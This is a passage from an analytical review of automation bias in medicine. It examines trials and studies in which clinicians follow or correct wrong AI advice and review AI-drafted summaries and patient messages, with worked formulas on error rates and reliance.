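Neither result is good or bad until someone measures how well the readers do alone. Suppose they would rate 75% of these mammograms correctly without help. The first system then costs them almost four percentage points, and the second gains them more than five. The break-even point is

p = (75 − 45.5) / (82.3 − 45.5) = 0.80,

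so a system that is right in more than 80% of cases would help them. But if they would get 85% right alone, no value of p would make the aid worthwhile, because they score only 82.3% even when every suggestion is correct. Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. Without an unaided baseline, they could not show that a system with a given error rate does harm overall.

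The formula also treats the two accuracies as fixed, but they may change. If complacency grows with reliability, readers will catch fewer of the better system's errors. Suppose that after months with a system that is right 95% of the time, the very experienced readers caught only 19.8% of its errors, the same rate as the inexperienced group. Their overall accuracy would fall only from 80.5% to 79.2%. A hospital that monitored average accuracy would hardly notice, even though these readers had lost more than half their ability to catch the software's mistakes.

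### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with an LLM as the adviser. They reported the results in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the trial later appeared in *NEJM AI*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

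Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional resources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Opening the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored each answer on the possible diagnoses it listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

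The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those exposed to errors averaged 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but the reported difference is 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This larger figure comes from a statistical model that estimates how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects, such as experience. Randomisation evens out such differences on average, but with 22 people in each group, one group can be somewhat stronger by chance. The wider adjusted gap implies that the group with the planted errors had a slight advantage, which hid part of the errors' effect.

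Both numbers also average over all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. Including physicians who never opened ChatGPT dilutes the average further. A separate score covered only the leading diagnosis. According to MedPath, a registry of clinical trials, it gave 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative. The averages on that score were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

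Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also included no physicians working without ChatGPT. In terms of the formula, it compared p = 1 with p = 0.5, and accuracy should be lower at p = 0.5 if physicians listen to advice at all. The trial measured how far accuracy fell among trained physicians who were free to ignore the advice. The same research group has since tested a behavioural nudge.

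An earlier trial included a group without AI, and the physicians who had AI seem to have relied on it too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians difficult vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a general habit of obeying machines cannot explain the result. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either possibility.

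Companies have since replaced the models used in both trials. Newer models should give correct advice more often, which raises p. New trials would have to test whether physicians catch the remaining errors.

### Counting changes of mind

Researchers can measure reliance more closely if they record a clinician's own answer first. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

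Without time pressure, the AI reduced participants' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. For patients, though, it often matters most whether the estimate falls above or below a threshold. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample below that level can give a falsely negative result. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, participants switched sides of the 25% line to match the AI. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38, making the classifications slightly worse overall.

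The study's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 estimates, and it falls within Goddard's range. Because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, the rate understates how often people gave way to wrong advice. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody repeated the task without it, and a pathologist whose estimate was 24% the first time might well have said 27% two weeks later anyway.

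To measure how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, Rosbach and colleagues used

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the AI's prediction and F the final estimate. Someone who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the prediction, and 1 means adopting it. The mean was 0.51, and it rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Time pressure did not produce more harmful switches, since there were 19 in each condition. But the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown, by 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With so few cases the researchers could only describe this difference, and a countdown is a poor imitation of a full waiting room.

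More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. People who felt surer of their answers while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine is reassuring. A doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted judgement may therefore be poor evidence that she has checked it.

An experiment in dermatology had physicians decide twice within minutes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint, built CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages with its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 correct ones. The paper's counts also make it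 possible to work out how they did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

These figures include the baseline that the Dratsch experiment lacked, which is needed to measure how much wrong answers misled the physicians. After seeing CORA's answer, they were 56 points less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right. Of that gap, 18.5 points came from wrong answers lowering their accuracy. Another 21 points arose because the questions CORA got wrong were harder for the physicians too, and the other 16 came from the benefit of its correct answers. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians gained far more than they lost. If both effects stayed the same size, a system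 that was right in only 54% of cases would still have helped them slightly overall.

Some of the gain may come from reconsidering alone, since no group reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA's. The physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a doctor who reads a chatbot's report before the patient comes in has not yet formed an opinion to defend.

### Explanations and citations

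Developers often show the reasons for an output to help users catch errors, and regulators have encouraged this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They showed 572 clinicians in 13 US states nine vignettes of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from systematically biased AI models, and some came with image-based explanations meant to show how the model had reached them. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not restore their accuracy.

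Citations should work better, because a reader can compare the source with the claim. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. When CORA was right and a physician was initially wrong, physicians who thought a citation supported the answer adopted it in 76.9% of cases, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23.

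A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. For example, a guideline paragraph on treating rosacea may seem to support a particular cream even though it doesn't cover which cream works best for this type of rosacea. The physicians in the study often treated a related passage as proof. Clinicians could make the same mistake with AI notes that link each sentence to part of the transcript, if they see a link and assume that the sentence matches what was said.

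The comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage generously because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment could settle this by attaching relevant, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same wrong answers. The physicians also kept their own correct answers in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and Chanda and colleagues point out that pure automation bias would bring that figure close to zero.

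### Wrong advice from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object, in a reply to the Qazi trial, that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A physician given a wrong diagnosis by a respected colleague or a textbook will probably do worse too. If these sources mislead physicians as much as a machine does, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice, and automation contributed little to the result.

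Giving another group the same planted errors under a human expert's name would distinguish anchoring from automation bias and also settle this objection. If that group did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the objection would stand. A further group with no recommendations would show how much either kind of error worsens performance compared with working alone.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians responded to advice on chest X-rays when it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians each saw eight cases with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from the AI system and half that it came from the radiologist.

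Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI or a human. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer than the supposed human advice, but they followed it about as often. A clinician who says she doesn't trust the software may therefore be no safer than one who does. Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% got both cases wrong.

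This is good evidence for the objection, but with only two cases of wrong advice per physician, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials, in which physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so extra trust in the machine could only help them. Both experiments used short written advice, so they don't show whether an LLM's longer, more polished prose would persuade physicians more than a colleague's.

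Even if clinicians follow wrong advice from colleagues just as readily, they meet machine advice in different circumstances. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians usually consult a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and the two can talk it over. Software may give its advice first, for every patient, and with no indication of doubt. A fault in a widely used product can also affect thousands of patients, while a colleague's mistaken belief affects those he is asked about. Whether the problem is specific to machines matters more for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI might help if people over-trust machines in particular, but changing when the advice appears would make more sense if they give too much weight to any opinion they hear before forming their own.

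### From test cases to patients

The experiments differ in how many errors they exposed clinicians to, and most used far more than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Planted | No |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | Commercial product, on cases selected to include many errors | Yes |
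| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes | Planted | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | Planted | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Working AI model | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | Working LLM system | Yes |

High error rates in these experiments distort the results in two directions. They exaggerate the effect on average accuracy, because wrong advice makes up a larger share of cases than it would in a clinic. But participants who see frequent mistakes may become suspicious, while a busy doctor who sees one bad suggestion a month may not. Doctors could therefore be more likely to follow any single piece of wrong advice in practice than in these experiments.

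Evidence from real care is scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians rejected a larger share of errors than the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these clinicians could look at the tracing, and real consequences may have made them more careful.

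None of the six experiments in the table had a patient in the room. A patient can make an error easier to catch by saying that she has never had the illness on the screen, but her presence can also add time pressure, as can the people waiting outside. The experiments also did not include editing a draft note, where the clinician has to find the error in a document before signing it.

Vignettes also make advice unusually easy to check. A physician in the Qazi trial who doubted ChatGPT's diagnosis could reread the case and find the details that contradicted it. But if a pre-visit report leaves out a patient's chest pain, rereading the report won't reveal the omission. It may read as a complete and sensible account of a sore shoulder, and the doctor will learn about the chest pain only if she asks or the patient brings it up.

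## Why errors survive a clinician's review of an AI draft

The doctor would not be able to tell from the report on the sore shoulder that chest pain is missing. Clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes, hospital summaries and replies face the same difficulty. Several studies have looked at what clinicians change in a draft, and a few at what they leave in.

### Searching a draft for errors

A draft summary makes dozens of claims, while a recommendation usually makes one. Most of the summary's claims are true, and the reviewer doesn't know which, if any, are false. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Either word is plausible, so medical knowledge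 alone won't expose the error. The reviewer has to remember this patient's heart scan or look it up.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the draft has no sentence to check. A reviewer can find false statements by checking each sentence of the draft against the record, but to find omissions she has to read the whole record and decide whether each item belongs in the summary. If the draft has 20 statements and the record has 400, she has to check 20 statements for accuracy but consider all 400 to find what is missing. Most of the 400 should be left out, so she has to judge which absences are mistakes.

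The ten physicians mostly liked the summaries. When they complained of inaccuracy, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, and the paper suggests that omissions may be the larger threat. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so there may have been more than they reported.

An AI scribe drafts its note from a conversation. A doctor who edits the note in the evening checks it against her memory of that morning's visit, unless she goes back to the transcript. If she has forgotten that the patient mentioned a fall, the note will look complete to her even if it omits the fall.

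### What full checking costs

An AI draft saves a clinician most of the writing, but she still has to read the patient's notes if she wants to check everything. In an invented example, a doctor needs ten minutes to read the notes and eight to write the hospital summary. With a draft, she still reads for ten minutes, then spends perhaps four comparing and editing, so she finishes in 14 minutes instead of 18. If she skips the notes and only tidies the draft, she finishes in four, so ten of the 14 minutes the draft could save her come from not checking it. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week has less to read and can check faster.

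*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports for patients on how well they are keeping to their treatment. The software places charts beside the text so that physicians can check each passage at a glance. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale on which 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" because doctors remain responsible for the whole report and so read every line, however accurate the draft is. The study included only three physicians, and its finding about time rests on their ratings rather than measured time.

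Replies to patients' messages are short, so a draft saves less time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system, where use of the drafts was only 19.4%. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so it produced four unneeded drafts for each reply. A clinician who spent five seconds looking at each unneeded draft would lose the 20 seconds saved.

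*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Timothy Burdick, a physician on a team that trains AI systems to match doctors' writing style, said in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. His team thinks better-matched drafts could save an hour or two a day, and it recommends short drafts because they are easier to fix.

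### Residents editing hospital summaries

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied editing directly at NYU Langone Health in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They took 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each had two versions of the hospital course, the narrative part of a discharge summary. The patient's own clinicians wrote one, and a tool in Epic's record system drafted the other with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

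Ten resident physicians edited the texts without knowing which ones the AI had written. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, aiming to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations.

| Mean per hospital course | AI draft | Physicians' text |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
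| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The share of text changed is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. To measure the change in meaning, the researchers compared the two versions much as BERTScore does, but as whole texts instead of word by word.

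Small and colleagues interpreted the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were closer to the quality standard from the start. They may have been, but a lenient reviewer could produce the same figures. Correcting "severe" to "moderate" takes five character changes, or 0.25% of a text of 2,000 characters. A resident who rephrased the opening paragraph and missed the error about the valve would score far higher on editing than one who corrected only that error.

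Eight attending physicians, who also didn't know which texts had started as AI drafts, then compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They found the edited AI versions more complete, and overall quality did not differ significantly. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the physicians' version in 52 (only slightly in 43 of these) and preferred the AI version in 19.

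The attendings attributed many of the AI confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool's design probably contributed. GPT-4 could not process the notes from a whole admission at once, so the software summarised them, combined the summaries by day and then summarised the changes from one day to the next. Newer models can read much more text and don't need this workaround.

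Automation bias would produce this pattern, in which residents with little time and a readable text changed less of it and left more errors in. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that AI can lead clinicians to believe its text is correct, and that busy people easily copy and paste without thinking about what one wrong sentence might do later.

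The experiment can't establish that this happened, though. The residents didn't know which texts a machine had written, so they had little basis for trusting a text because it came from one. Some may have guessed, since the AI drafts were all of similar length (a standard deviation of 31 words, compared with 135 for the physicians' texts). Polished prose could also make readers less careful even when they don't know who wrote it, but a colleague's polished summary should have the same effect.

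The residents were also reviewing drafts about patients they didn't know. In their commentary *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar record may have been too little to detect subtle errors. However sceptical she is, a resident who never learned that the patient stopped a drug on day three can't correct a draft that lists it as current, whereas the treating doctor might have spotted the error at once.

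The attendings rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many confabulations the original drafts contained. If the AI drafts had more to begin with, residents could have caught the same share in both kinds of text and still left more in the AI ones. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible explanation, alongside the model's training, the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes and the design of the study. A future study could help separate these explanations by planting identical errors in both kinds of text and telling only half of the residents who wrote what.

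### Errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) used drafts with known errors in a simulated message inbox. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians (65% to 75%) left it in or didn't correct it adequately, according to Epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe.

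Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent without edits. If those percentages refer to the 20 physicians who saw each draft, seven to nine of them sent it unedited, and at least four others must have edited it without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those four or more physicians as careful reviewers.

The simulation measured how often physicians fix errors in a draft, which is the number a hospital most needs. It provides less evidence about why they miss errors. No group of physicians reviewed the same wrong replies labeled as a colleague's work, and nobody knows how many errors the 20 physicians would have made in replies they wrote themselves. Physicians may also read less closely when no real patient will receive the message.

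An AI draft can change a clinician's reply without adding anything false. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a study in which Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when physicians worked from AI drafts, the content of their replies became more like the drafts. Companies have since replaced the models of that period, but it isn't obvious that better-written drafts would remove this effect. Suppose a doctor would have told a patient to come in this afternoon. The draft offers three sound paragraphs on managing symptoms at home, so she corrects a detail and sends it. A reviewer who checked the reply sentence by sentence would approve it because every sentence is true, even though it leaves out the advice to come in.

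### What patients think of drafted replies

The patient is the last person who can catch an error in a reply, and she may be the only one who knows, for example, that she stopped taking a drug it mentions. Whether she looks for errors may depend on whether she knows software wrote the draft. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023 for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), and 1,455 of 2,511 responded.

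Participants read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians had written half of the replies and GPT-3.5 the other half. The researchers labelled each reply as human-written or AI-written, or left it unlabelled. They made some of the labels false to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

Patients rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt, perhaps because the AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the text. If the two effects add up, a correctly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than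 a correctly labeled physician's reply.

The survey by Cavalier and colleagues can't show whether patients experience automation bias, though they suggest that patients do not and may even have the reverse. It measured how satisfied people were with a message, not whether they would follow it if it was wrong, and study physicians had already reviewed the AI replies for accuracy. The radiologists rated supposed AI advice as poorer but followed it about as often anyway, which shows that people's opinion of advice doesn't always predict whether they follow it. The survey respondents had also volunteered to advise their health system, and about 80% of those whose education was on file had a degree.

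In a follow-up survey of 893 respondents, the most popular of five disclosure statements, ranked first by a third, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The wording is reassuring because it names the doctor as the author. But if Dr. T. had sent the draft unedited, as many physicians in the Biro simulation did, the statement would mislead the patient about how much checking had taken place.

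### Few reported harms at Stanford

Results from a real hospital ward look much better. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (Grolleau and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford researchers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. From August to October 2025, the tool drafted a summary every night for each patient on a 24-bed unit and emailed it to the attending physician, who could use or ignore it. The 11 physicians used AI content in 219 of 384 discharge summaries.

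The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts could not have caused harm even without editing. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, reports that 11 of the others had potential for mild harm, which the physicians mostly thought unlikely, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. The physicians reported no potential for severe harm.

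Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* explains the moderate case. The draft noted the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that a nine-day course was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so even trained readers who find an omission can disagree about whether it matters.

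These error counts came from physicians' feedback forms. A physician who overlooked an omission could not report it, and one in a hurry may not have filled in the form. Feedback covered 88 of the 219 drafts physicians used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, some of which may have gone unused because they were bad. Even if the 100 drafts with feedback had been a random sample, finding no severe harm among them would be compatible with a true rate of severe harm of up to about 3%.

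When UCSF reviewers set out to find errors in AI discharge summaries, they found 2.91 per summary. The pilot's lower count may partly reflect its newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and partly errors that nobody noticed or reported. The harm ratings applied to the drafts before editing, so the pilot did not measure how many errors reached the next doctor.

The Stanford physicians seem to have been good reviewers. Unlike the residents at NYU, they knew their patients, and they appear to have spent time on the drafts. They believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but time logs showed that it saved three minutes at best, and two of the seven physicians with earlier data took longer than before. The researchers' explanation is that revising and checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one. Burnout scores also fell, though the pilot had no comparison group. Epocrates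 (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond to these gains by pressing physicians to see more patients. That pressure would also leave less time for checking drafts.

April Liang, a physician and co-author, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to anaemia that the patient's primary care team needed to know about. This was useful because a doctor writing alone might have missed it. But a doctor who first learns of a condition from the draft cannot check it against memory, and patients with long, complicated stays also have the longest records to search.

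### How much clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked staff at a large Romanian hospital and its medical university about their use of generative AI. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used it for documentation at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, mainly for referral and discharge letters. They said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

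People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figure may be below 70%. Checking a draft line by line catches false statements better than omissions. The 20 users who had never seen a serious error may have had better drafts or checked them less carefully.

Users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the output (a rank correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less may also sustain trust, since people who rarely check rarely find errors. A survey at a single point in time can't show which effect is present, and both may occur in the same person.

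Worry about errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people check everything, since 73% of the regular users were concerned about factual mistakes. Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) found similar concern among 38 Australian GPs who tried a prototype record system. The GPs considered the system less safe the more it automated, and about a third rated its most automated features, such as writing a complete note from a whole consultation, as probably or definitely unsafe. The researchers collected opinions about a prototype and did not test whether the GPs who doubted it caught more errors.

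### How many errors remain

The number of errors in a signed document depends on the draft and on the review:

remaining errors = draft errors × (1 − share caught) + errors added in editing.

The last term covers mistakes that the clinician introduces, for example by deleting a correct dose. With invented numbers per summary, the formula shows how a better draft can lead to a worse document:

| | Older draft | Better draft, same review | Better draft, laxer review |
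|---|---|---|---|
| Draft errors | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share caught | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Errors added in editing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Remaining errors | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Suppose doctors catch 75% of the errors in an AI draft, and a better draft has half as many errors. If doctors respond by checking less carefully and catch only 40% of them, more errors remain than before. The break-even catch rate is 50%, because missing 50% of errors instead of 25% offsets the halving of draft errors.

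A hospital that relied on feedback forms would miss this. Even if doctors reported every error they caught, reports would fall from 3 per summary (75% of 4 errors) to 0.8 (40% of 2). The tool would seem much better, even though signed summaries contained more errors than before.

Laxer review can do this much damage only where review was already good. Suppose doctors catch 30% of errors, roughly what the physicians in the Biro simulation managed. After review, the older draft then has 4 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 2.9 errors. The better draft has two even if nobody reads it, so where doctors already miss most errors, improving the draft reduces errors even if review becomes laxer.

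The formula also gives a rough target for reviewers. In the UCSF comparison, the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. To match the physicians, reviewers would have to correct 37% of the AI's errors and add none, since 2.91 × (1 − 0.37) is about 1.8. The physicians in the Biro simulation corrected each error 25% to 35% of the time. This comparison is only rough because messages and discharge summaries are different tasks, newer models may start with fewer errors, and a wrong date counts the same as a wrong dose.

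A single catch rate can also hide how much detection varies by type of error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a draft contains one false statement and three omissions, and that doctors catch 80% of false statements but only 20% of omissions. They would catch 35% of the errors overall, and on average 2.4 of the 2.6 errors left would be omissions. A hospital that tested these doctors by planting only false statements in drafts would measure a catch rate of 80%.

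## How AI interviews and recording change the consultation

A reviewer who compares a note with a recording of the visit can find what the note left out, but only if somebody said it. AI tools can also change what people say. A chatbot that takes the history beforehand leaves the doctor with fewer questions to ask, and a patient may speak more guardedly when software is listening. The tools could improve the conversation, though, if patients arrive with their story in order or doctors stop typing and look at the patient.

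### Shorter visits after a chatbot interview

In the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues randomly assigned a third of patients to have a chatbot interview on their own before seeing a specialist, a third to have one with an assistant's help, and a third to go straight to the specialist. Their analysis covered 2,069 people, who saw specialists in 24 fields. The assistant's help made no significant difference, so the table omits that group.

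| Mean result | Chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by doctors | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients used the chatbot first, yet patients rated them higher. Doctors who had read the report could start with the problem, and patients had just practised describing their illness. Including the three and a half minutes with the chatbot, questions and answers took about 6.7 minutes per patient, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Patients who used the chatbot had more time to describe their illness, but they spent less than half of that time with a doctor.

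Patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings. Those who used the chatbot may have felt better about the whole visit because they had just tried something new, while those who heard about it but didn't get it may have felt they missed out. The visit lengths are more reliable because they came from the chatbot platform and hospital records. The doctors' ratings are the least informative because the "report" for patients without the chatbot, which scored 1.73, gave only age and sex.

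The setting may also explain part of the benefit. A doctor with four minutes per patient has little time to take a history, so a prepared report may help her more than it would help a doctor with 20 minutes. Good ratings also don't rule out missed concerns, because a patient can be satisfied with a brisk, friendly visit without noticing that nobody asked about her fear of surgery.

### Whether the specialists followed the report

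Tao and colleagues also looked for automation bias and report "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". They took 876 clinical notes, 576 about patients who had used the chatbot and 300 about patients who had not. They trained a computer program on two-thirds of the notes, then tested whether it could identify which group each remaining note came from. If the reports had changed what doctors wrote, the program should have been able to distinguish the groups.

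The researchers scored the program with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of chatbot patients' notes it identified correctly, FP the number of other notes it wrongly assigned to chatbot patients, and FN the number of chatbot patients' notes it missed. The score was 0.57. Tossing a coin for all 876 notes would give about 288 true positives, 150 false positives and 288 false negatives, which also works out at 0.57. The program was guessing.

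But a doctor can follow wrong advice and still write an ordinary note. Suppose the chatbot suggests acid reflux for a man whose chest pain comes from his heart, and the doctor agrees. The doctor's note will look like any other note about reflux, and doctors write those about patients in both groups. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes, but replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one doesn't change the number of diagnoses.

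Judging by the reported rates of agreement and disagreement, doctors also left each section of the note blank for roughly 24% to 31% of the chatbot patients. It is impossible to tell from a blank section whether the report influenced the doctor.

The researchers also had doctors read the report on the patient's phone, outside the hospital's record system, to prevent them from pasting it into their notes. The absence of copied text is therefore weak evidence of what doctors would do with a report that opened inside the record. Tao and colleagues suggest that future versions could serve as templates for clinical notes, which would remove this barrier.

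Where doctors did write something, it agreed with the chatbot's report at least 92% of the time. This could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that doctors tended to follow it, or both. Unlike those who ran the vignette trials, the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't count how often doctors accepted a wrong suggestion. Another way to separate the explanations would be to have the chatbot interview every patient but hide half of the reports from the doctors. If doctors who never saw a report agreed with it just as often, the reports probably weren't swaying the doctors who did see them.

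The doctors' own answers suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions. Of those 72, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature, and 56 named its help with the medical history. Doctors probably wouldn't value the suggested diagnoses so highly if the suggestions never affected their thinking. But using a suggested diagnosis isn't automation bias if the doctor weighs it properly, and the reports listed evidence for and against each possibility to encourage this.

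### A supervised chatbot in Boston

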